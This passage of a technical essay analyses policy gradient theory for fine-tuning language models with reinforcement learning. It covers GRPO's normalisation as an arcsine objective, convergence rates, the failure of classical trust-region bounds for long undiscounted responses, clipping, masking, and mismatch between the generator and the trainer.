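The policy gradient theorem of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, is

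∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a).

Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. For text with γ = 1, it is the probability that generation reaches the prefix s. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the formula above is the one from the first section with Q in place of the advantage.

Changing the policy also changes which prefixes it reaches, yet the formula contains no derivative of d(s). Differentiating V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) gives one term with ∇π and one with ∇Q. In text generation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), and the reward doesn't depend on θ, so ∇Q(s, a) = ∇V(s′). Repeating the step at s′ and at every later prefix leaves only terms with ∇π, each weighted by the probability of reaching its prefix. The argument requires only that the probabilities are differentiable in θ, and Sutton and colleagues assumed far fewer parameters than states, so the theorem applies to a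 language model as fully as to a table.

Subtracting a baseline b(s) from Q(s, a) leaves the gradient unchanged, because

Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The baseline must not depend on the action. GRPO breaks this rule slightly, since the group mean includes the response being scored. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this does no harm:

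rᵢ − mean of the group = ((G − 1)/G) × (rᵢ − mean of the other responses).

The other responses are independent of response i, so their mean reward is a valid baseline. With eight responses, using the mean reward of the full group instead shrinks the average gradient by an eighth without changing its direction.

Replacing Q with a learned critic can bias the gradient. Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient stays exact if the critic has reached its best fit and its gradient with respect to its own parameters equals ∇ log π. For a softmax over weighted features, the critic must be linear in the same features. The separate network PPO uses as a critic does not meet this condition.

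### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt with rewards of 0 and 1. In a very large group, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin √p.

GRPO therefore does gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and give an exact formula for finite groups. The table uses their formula to show how strongly GRPO weights ∇p at different success rates.

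| Success rate | Very large group | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 3.9 |

With 16 responses, the weight cannot exceed √15, about 3.9. GRPO does favour hard prompts, as is commonly said, but the idealised formula greatly overstates the effect for very hard prompts.

For a single prompt, the change of objective leaves the optimum the same, because 2 arcsin √p rises whenever p does. The optimum also stays the same if the network can solve every prompt perfectly. It can change when prompts compete for shared parameters. Suppose a network can either solve one prompt 50% of the time and another never, or solve both 20% of the time. The first option has the higher average success rate (25% against 20%), but the second has the higher arcsine objective (0.93 against 0.79). At high success rates, GRPO's objective favors uneven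 results instead. It is higher for solving one prompt always and the other half the time than for solving both 80% of the time, although the second option has the higher average success rate. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain success rate.

Other training choices also change the objective. Davis and Recht show that training only on correct samples, with equal weight, approximately maximises the average log success rate across prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) extends this to data selection, since choosing some prompts more often also reweights their gradients. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong. If a developer replaces these with groups from other prompts, the relative weights of the prompts stay the same on average. With 16 responses per group, resampling the same prompt until its group contains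 both right and wrong responses would multiply the weight of a prompt with a 1% success rate by 6.7.

### Where the KL penalty goes

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* examines what happens when a developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then rescales the penalty too. If the intended objective is 2 arcsin √p − β KL, where p is the prompt's success rate, the penalty's weight is too large by a factor of about 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 at a 50% success rate and 10 at 1%.

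Whether this is a mistake depends on the target. Dividing the reward and the penalty by the same number preserves their balance, so for one prompt and an unrestricted policy, the average gradient still vanishes at the Gibbs policy. Adding the penalty after normalising the reward moves the optimum. In an earlier example, the reference policy was right 10% of the time, and the Gibbs policy at β = 0.5 was right 45% of the time. With the arcsine objective and the same β, the optimal policy is right every time.

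In the paper's experiments, GRPO with the KL penalty in the reward collapsed for all three Qwen3 models tested, while the runs with the penalty elsewhere did not. Normalisation probably contributed to the collapse. When all five responses in a group are right, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty, and normalisation scales up that difference, as it did with small shaping bonuses. Shah and colleagues had stable runs with the penalty in the reward, which suggests that this placement alone does not cause collapse.

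### Normalisation as a step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* gives the best theoretical case for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. It proves that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p, as a function of the parameters, is at most proportional to p(1 − p). A larger step is safe where the curvature is low, and the division makes the step larger there. The resulting bound on GRPO's convergence is tighter than the bound for the plain gradient if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4, which is its value at a success rate of 20% or 80%.

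The proof assumes exact gradients, fixed features, one correct answer per prompt and no overlap between the features of different prompts. The last assumption reconciles this account with the previous one. Rescaling a prompt's gradient changes only how fast the model learns that prompt if prompts share nothing, but it also changes the outcome if they compete for parameters. A tighter upper bound doesn't prove that training is faster, though experiments on school and competition mathematics gave some support. Normalisation helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion parameters the difference was within the noise.

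The original GRPO loss also divides each response's contribution by its length. Suppose half the responses are right, so that centred rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. Each token of a wrong answer gets −0.005 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.0025 if it has 200. Per token, training therefore penalises long wrong answers less and rewards short right ones more. The baseline no longer cancels, because length depends on the actions. Dr. GRPO, another variant, drops the division by the standard deviation and also addresses this length effect.

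### Convergence in a table

A correct gradient guarantees little about where training ends. Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks to zero if the step sizes fall slowly enough, the rewards and the policy's second derivatives are bounded, and any critic meets their condition. But the gradient is also zero at a poor local optimum, such as the "many thanks" policy in the first section, so training could end there.

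A softmax table has no such traps. Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent with a small fixed step size reaches the best policy in the limit, provided that training starts in every state with positive probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, add a rate. For a single state with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall after t updates is at most

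1 / (c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. From a uniform start with K actions, the bound is 5K²/t. If each action is a complete response of 500 tokens, K exceeds 10^2,349, and the bound says nothing until after 10^4,698 updates. They also prove that no better dependence on t is possible without regularisation. An entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, makes the error shrink exponentially, but training then converges to the optimum of the penalised objective.

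The constant c can be much smaller than the starting probability. For example, three answers might have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and current probabilities of 1%, 89% and 10%. Each answer's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This product is 0.002 for the best answer and 0.070 for the second-best. The second-best answer's score rises so much more that the best answer becomes less likely, even though its advantage is the highest. The theorem guarantees that the best answer's probability will eventually recover.

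Over many steps, such delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a decision process with at most three actions per state in which exact gradient ascent from a uniform policy needs at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The important states form a chain, and each takes roughly as long to learn as the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If the first state took 1,000 updates, the twenty-first would take about 10^173. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slow progress to the best action having a probability close to zero.

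This is a worst case for infinite-horizon discounted problems with γ above 0.96, so it doesn't imply that fine-tuning is equally slow. But it does show that a proof of convergence in the tabular setting is no evidence that training will finish in a realistic time.

### How long does a rare answer take?

The simplest case has one right response and one wrong one, with rewards of 1 and 0. Under exact gradient ascent in a softmax table, the score of the right response rises at the rate p(1 − p) and the score of the wrong one falls at the same rate. With very small steps, the success rate then follows

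dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p appears because the gradient is small when success is rare, and the other because changing a score has little effect on a small probability. Starting from a small p, the time to reach 50% is about 1/(2p), where time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The table compares this with two other update rules.

| Starting success rate | Plain gradient | GRPO, very large group | Natural policy gradient |
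|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001% | 500,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

The natural policy gradient corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. In a softmax table, it adds a multiple of each action's advantage to that action's score, without first multiplying by the action's probability. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method gets within ε of the best value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states and actions there are. Li and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain the practical success of PPO, which descends from the natural policy gradient.

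The times in both faster columns assume exact averages. At p = 10^−6, a group of 16 responses contains a success only about 16 times in a million, and GRPO learns nothing from the other groups. When a group does contain a success, one update with a step size of 1 raises the odds of success by just 62%. Averaged over groups of 16, GRPO's time from this starting point is about 129,000, far closer to the plain gradient's than to the idealised 1,000. The natural policy gradient needs the advantage of the right response, which the learner can't know before sampling it.

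Even on ordinary data, groups often contain only correct or only incorrect responses. For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. They also calculated that a group needs 11 responses to give 95% of the idealised GRPO gradient at a success rate of 50%, and 69 at a success rate of 5%. These group sizes matter only to a developer who wants the arcsine objective, because without the division by the standard deviation, the average gradient is correct for any group size, apart from the constant (G − 1)/G.

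### What carries over to a network?

The slow start also occurs in language model fine-tuning. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its rewards under the current policy is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. The proof uses the softmax over output tokens, which every standard language model has, and the paper extends the result to PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, which prompts with varied rewards still dominate. A reward model causes the same problem if it gives all of a prompt's responses nearly the same score.

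The guarantee of reaching the best policy does not carry over to language model fine-tuning. In a softmax table, each state's scores can change independently, so the gradient is never exactly zero while the policy can still be improved. The gradient can become tiny near a bad policy that almost always takes the same action, but the proofs show that exact gradient ascent eventually gets past such policies. When prompts share parameters, an improvement on one can cancel an improvement on another, leaving a zero gradient at a poor policy. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* notes that this can happen even with fixed features, so its own convergence rates are only for reaching points where the gradient is zero.

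Some weaker or more specialised guarantees exist. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) addresses the case with an entropy bonus. For the natural policy gradient with limited features, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall by a sum that includes

√( D ε / (1 − γ)³ ),

where ε is the squared error of the best fit to the values, and D measures how much more often the best policy visits some state than training starts there. The largest possible shortfall is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.998, a horizon of about 500 tokens, the bound is therefore vacuous unless Dε is below 0.002. If D is a million, ε must be below 2 × 10^−9.

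### Does the base model set the limit?

Davis and Recht conclude that fine-tuning on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce any. More generally, the number of attempts needed to find the first correct answer depends on how likely the base model is to produce one. If exactly one of a million equally plausible answers is right and the reward is only 0 or 1, even a search that never repeats an answer needs about 500,000 attempts on average, and independent sampling needs a million. Better gradient estimates cannot reduce these numbers, because every attempt before the first success earns a reward of 0.

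But a model can have a low success rate even when it has the necessary skills. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time. It then completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If a checker could confirm each step and sampling continued from the last correct one, the model would need only about 40 attempts at single steps. D also measures this effect, since restarting from good prefixes starts training closer to the states that the best policy visits.

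Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) try this in *ExTra* without a checker for the steps. When every response in a group fails, their method picks the prefix that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and later samples new endings from it. Uncertainty was only weakly correlated with a prefix's chance of success (−0.23 over 600 prefixes). The method also gives a bonus to correct solutions that differ from earlier ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the combination solved 73.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 66.4% for GRPO. Restarting alone lowered GRPO's share by 1.2 percentage points and the bonus alone raised it by 4.2, so the restarts seem to help only when the model has varied attempts to restart from.

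Shared parameters offer another way around the barrier. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time, so it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. A tabular policy would improve on this problem only through those rare successes. A network could also improve by training on easy problems that need a single step. If that training raised the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model would solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time without ever having been rewarded for solving it. Parameter sharing can therefore make learning far faster than in a table, even though it removes the guarantee of global convergence.

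Trained models solve more problems in a moderate number of attempts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the share of AIME 2024 competition problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO without a KL penalty raised this share from 12.9% to 25.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 35.3% to 53.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These gains don't establish that training produced solutions the base model couldn't find. If the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Raising the success rate to 20% increases that chance to 97%, even if the model learns no new kind of solution.

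Studies that allow many more attempts, such as those Dymetman cites, sometimes find that the base model solves more problems than the trained one. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent in those cases, but it doesn't rule out new solutions to particular problems. Testing for them directly takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that a base model's success rate on one problem is below one in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

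## Is each update still guaranteed to improve the policy?

In classical reinforcement learning, an update that changes the policy only slightly, and in the right direction, is guaranteed not to lower the expected reward. This guarantee applies to every update, whereas convergence theorems describe where training ends. PPO is based on this result. The identity behind it holds exactly for text generation, but the guarantee covers only updates far smaller than the ones developers make.

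### What an update gains

Let μ be the policy that wrote the current batch of responses and π the updated policy. In 2002, Kakade and Langford proved the performance difference identity, which for text with γ = 1 is

J(π) − J(μ) = Σₜ E_π[ A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The identity averages the old policy μ's advantages over responses from the new policy π. In text generation, a token's advantage is its reward plus the change in μ's value, so the advantages along a response add up to the response's reward minus V^μ(prompt). Averaging over π's responses gives J(π) − J(μ). Like the policy gradient theorem, the identity holds for networks as well as tables.

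An update cannot make the policy worse if the new policy's choices have a non-negative average advantage in every state. A developer can meet this condition one state at a time when the policy is stored in a table, but not when states share parameters.

The developer also has responses only from the old policy. Training therefore maximises a surrogate, which weights each state by how often the old policy reaches it:

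L(π) = Σₜ E_μ[ ρₜ A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) ], where ρₜ = π/μ is the ratio that PPO clips.

Suppose the translation model starts by choosing every token with probability 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 0.375. After an update, it writes "thank" 90% of the time, follows "thank" with "you" only 20% of the time, and always follows "many" with "thanks".

| State | Average advantage of the new choices | Old policy reaches it | New policy reaches it |
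|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | +0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| After "thank" | −0.30 | 50% | 90% |
| After "many" | +0.25 | 50% | 10% |

The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075, but the true change is 0.10 − 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.145. The surrogate adds up the effects of changing each token separately and leaves out the interactions between them. Here, the update sends more responses to the state where it made the model worse.

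In 2015, Schulman and co-authors limited this error with a penalty, in the paper that introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Let D be the largest TV distance between π and μ in any state, and ξ the largest absolute advantage. In the form given by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, the bound is

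J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4γξD² / (1 − γ)².

If the right side is positive, the update improves the policy. The right side is zero when the policy doesn't change, so a developer who maximised it exactly would never make the policy worse. The penalty depends on the new policy's distance from the policy that generated the batch, not its distance from the reference model.

### Without a discount, the trust region vanishes

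The penalty divides by (1 − γ)², which is zero at γ = 1. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, derive the effect on the trust region, the set of policies that the classical theory allows an update to reach. Its radius in TV distance is (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00013 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the radius is zero, so the region contains only the old policy. Discounting is a poor fix, because at γ = 0.999 a reward that arrives 4,096 tokens later keeps only 1.7% of its value.

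The collapse comes from this particular formula, whose derivation allows for responses of unlimited length. *Fibration Policy Optimization* recommends tuning the radius rather than abandoning trust regions for text. It cites GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips one averaged ratio per response. GSPO trains stably with a setting that corresponds to an average TV distance of about 0.014 per token.

### The price of length

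For responses of at most T tokens, a bound exists at γ = 1. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest TV distance at any token. At position t, the new choices have an average advantage of at most 2ε in size, and the distribution over prefixes has shifted by at most (t − 1)ε. Multiplying these and doubling the result gives an error of at most 4(t − 1)ε² at that position. The sum over all positions is

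2T(T − 1)ε².

The square of T appears because the changes at any two positions can interact. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the bound for T = 4,096 and a per-token KL divergence of at most δ = 10^−4. By Pinsker's inequality, ε ≤ √(δ/2), the update then shifts at most 0.7 percentage points of probability at any token. Even so, the bound allows an error of 4,096 × 4,095 × 10^−4, or about 1,677, on a reward that cannot exceed 1.

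They then tighten the bound in several ways.

| Information used | Growth with T | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token KL of at most 10^−4, classical bound | T² | 1,677 |
| Per-token KL, with every TV distance capped at 1 | T | 114 |
| Per-token KL, with Pinsker's inequality applied to whole prefixes | T^(3/2) | 35 |
| Per-token KL and a whole-response KL of 0.01 | T | 8.2 |
| TV distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 per response | T | 4.1 |

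The last two rows need extra assumptions. If the KL divergence at every token were 10^−4, the total for the whole response would be 0.41, so a total of 0.01 means that the distributions at most tokens hardly change.

At these values, Li and colleagues' guarantee certifies an update only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1. No policy can gain more than 1, so the guarantee is vacuous here, although they call it non-vacuous. The assumptions themselves are more informative. A TV distance of 0.05 between whole responses limits the change in expected reward to 0.05, but doesn't show whether the reward rises or falls.

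If all the KL divergences shrink by the same factor, and the TV distances by its square root, the bound falls below 1 at a per-token KL of about 2.4 × 10^−5. But the penalty must also be smaller than the predicted gain. Shrinking the update helps, because halving the changes in probability roughly halves the gain but quarters the penalty. Even in the most favourable case, where the surrogate predicts the full gain of 0.05, the changes in probability would have to be about 80 times smaller before the gain exceeded the penalty. That corresponds to a per-token KL of about 1.5 × 10^−8.

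*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same T² bound and adds a second bound without the square. The second bound's penalty is 4ξ times the sum of the average TV distances at all tokens, where ξ is now the largest absolute reward. The paper describes this bound as tighter for long responses, which is true when the T² bound is large. But each state's contribution to the surrogate is at most 2ξ times its TV distance, so the surrogate can never exceed half the penalty, and the second bound cannot certify any improvement.

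### A condition that no batch can confirm

Every number in the table depends on the per-token limit holding in every context the old policy can reach. Because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, those contexts include every possible string of up to 4,096 tokens. A training batch contains a few hundred or a few thousand responses, so it covers only a tiny fraction of them.

A small average divergence is not enough either. *Trust Region Masking* proves this with an example in which the two policies have a KL divergence of 1 in a single context and are identical elsewhere. If the old policy reaches that context with probability p, the whole-response KL is p, which can be as small as we like, while the largest per-token KL stays at 1. If p is one in a million, a batch of 512 responses has a 0.05% chance of including that context.

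*Trust Region Masking* computes the KL divergence at every token of every sampled response and drops the whole response from the update if any token exceeds the limit. Dropping only that token would not make the theorem apply, because the two policies would still differ just as much in that context.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the response does not restore the guarantee. The bound requires the limit to hold everywhere, and the mask removes a response only when the limit has failed. They instead use masking to test whether the limit holds and to keep unreliable gradients out of the update. For the test, they recommend an acceptance rate above 70%, although strictly a single rejected response shows that the limit does not hold everywhere.

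They also derive a guarantee that doesn't need the condition. It takes the surrogate for the accepted responses and subtracts an error bound for those responses, the rejection rate, and the TV distance between whole responses. This guarantee can never certify a gain. With rewards between 0 and 1, the accepted responses cannot contribute a gain larger than that TV distance, so the result is never positive.

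Masking also favours short responses. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, the method keeps 95% of responses with 500 tokens, 66% of those with 4,096 and 14% of those with 20,000. Li and colleagues propose variants that use an average over the response, but these are less closely tied to the theorem.

### Why clipping does not enforce the limit

PPO and GRPO clip only the sampled token's probability ratio ρ between the new and old policies, usually at 0.8 and 1.2, rather than measuring the distance between the policies. Averaged over tokens drawn from the old policy, |ρ − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so a single ratio gives a noisy estimate of that distance.

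Qi and colleagues give an example of how inaccurate the estimate can be. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has changed by only about one percentage point. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although the probability has changed by 19 percentage points. The KL divergence in the second case is at least 0.18, which is 1,800 times the limit in the example above.

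Even perfectly enforced clipping would not make the bound useful. If every ratio in every context stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the TV distance could still reach 0.1 at each token. At that distance, the classical penalty over 4,096 tokens would be about 335,000.

Clipping does not keep the ratios in that range anyway, because a clipped token's probability can keep changing as training on other tokens changes the shared parameters. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, all ratios should equal 1, so clipping has no effect, however large the step is. Small changes also accumulate across tokens. If each of 4,096 tokens becomes 1% more likely and none is clipped, the whole response becomes about 5 × 10^17 times as likely.

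Clipping is also one-sided. When a token has a negative advantage and its ratio is far above 1.2, PPO keeps the full gradient. This is normally sensible, because a bad token has become more likely and the update should reverse that. It becomes harmful when the large ratio comes from a numerical error.

### Two engines, one set of weights

Such errors arise because most training systems generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another, built for numerical accuracy. Given the same weights and prefix, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the next token.

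One cause is that the order of additions can change the result on a computer. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256 because the format cannot store 257, while 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. The two programs split long sums differently, and some generators also store intermediate results at lower precision. The resulting differences are usually tiny.

Gaps between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities can become large in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny difference can change which ones they select. Li and colleagues describe probabilities jumping between about 0.9 and 0.001. If the generator assigns a token 0.001 and the trainer assigns it 0.9, the ratio is 900 before any update. (Their text has the two values the other way round, which would make the ratio 1/900.) The KL divergence in that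 context is at least 2.3, about 23,000 times the limit of 10^−4. If the token also has a negative advantage, PPO multiplies its gradient by 900.

A third source of mismatch is delay, since large systems often continue to generate with old weights while the trainer updates them.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, note that using the same 16-bit format in the trainer and the generator helps, but the format tried has a narrow range, which makes numerical overflow more likely. The two programs still differ in their low-level code and in how they divide work between processors. The paper also points out that users will talk to the generator's version of the model. Even a valid guarantee for the trainer's version would therefore not cover the model that developers deploy.

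For this problem, the theorem does lead to the right practical choice. The policy μ in the bound is the one that generated the responses, so the ratio must use the generator's probabilities. Many open-source systems instead recompute the old probabilities with the trainer, so the clipping rule doesn't account for the mismatch between trainer and generator. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable training run to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. Using the generator's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they put at about 25% of the training cost.

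### Do methods based on the theory work better?

*Trust Region Masking* tested its method by training Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics with GRPO and 16 responses per prompt. It measured performance on AIME25, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. With PPO's clipping, the mismatch between the two programs grew and the score fell, more than they did without clipping. Masking kept training stable whether it limited the largest KL divergence in a response (to 0.05) or the average (to 0.001). When the limits were doubled, each criterion failed on its own, but the two worked in combination.

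The training curves are reasonable evidence that masking helps, but not that the theorem explains why. A limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the worked example. At that limit, with no other information, the best of the bounds allows an error of about 2,600 for 4,096 tokens. The average criterion also worked, although the paper proves that an average cannot control the quantity in the bound.

Qi and colleagues propose a different algorithm, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which replaces the ratio with an estimate of the distance between the two policies. The simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, |π(a | s) − μ(a | s)|. If this change exceeds a threshold, DPPO blocks updates that would increase it.

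In their stability test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO nearly reached it, while methods without a trust region collapsed despite a learning rate of only about 10^−6. To find the cause, the researchers added the smallest restriction that prevented the collapse. They blocked updates on wrong answers when a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which affected no more than 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent the collapse.

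Clipping also slowed learning. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing it for tokens with a probability below 0.1 sped up training. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often in another model included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often introduce a new step in an argument. In larger experiments, on models with up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO.

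These results support measuring changes in probability instead of ratios, but DPPO's thresholds are unrelated to the bound. The larger experiments mostly allowed a TV distance of 0.2 per token and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. At those values, the classical penalty is about 21 million. The change in one token's probability is also only a lower limit on the TV distance, so the true distance may be larger.

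Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to other measures of distance, including KL, in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their "atomic" estimate multiplies the sampled token's contribution to the distance by the token's probability under the old policy, so large relative changes to rare tokens count for less. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each method and averaged the scores over four mathematics and four programming benchmarks.

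| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| TV distance, atomic estimate | 36.3 | 54.9 |
| KL divergence, atomic estimate | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The fourth row is DPPO with twice the threshold, because the atomic estimate of the TV distance is half the change in probability. Doubling the threshold alone changed the mathematics score by 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.5-point gap between DPPO and the best method. The KL version's advantage is clearer in programming.

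The accompanying theorem cannot explain that advantage. It replaces the TV distance in the TV bound with a larger quantity, so the guarantee for KL is weaker than the one for TV. It also keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite without a discount, and the experiments used undiscounted rewards and responses of up to 20,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues chose their thresholds to match the lower clipping limit of 0.8 in ordinary PPO.

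The theory has usefully guided the design of these algorithms by directing attention to how much probability moves and by identifying the generator as the policy to measure from. But the thresholds come from tuning or from older algorithms, and the theorems are mainly used to justify them afterwards. Results from Liu and colleagues support this. When they penalised the mismatch between generator and trainer, including small differences in the penalty slowed learning and lowered the final score. Tolerating small differences worked better, even though the bound always improves as the distance shrinks.

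Even a certified update would be guaranteed to improve only the reward used in training. When Qi and colleagues trained a chat model against a reward model, DPPO's learned reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on an independent chat benchmark. Quality therefore still needs to be checked independently. At a success rate near 50%, detecting a gain of one percentage point with a standard error of half a point takes about 20,000 independent responses from each policy. That is too many to collect after every update, but practical for occasional checkpoints.
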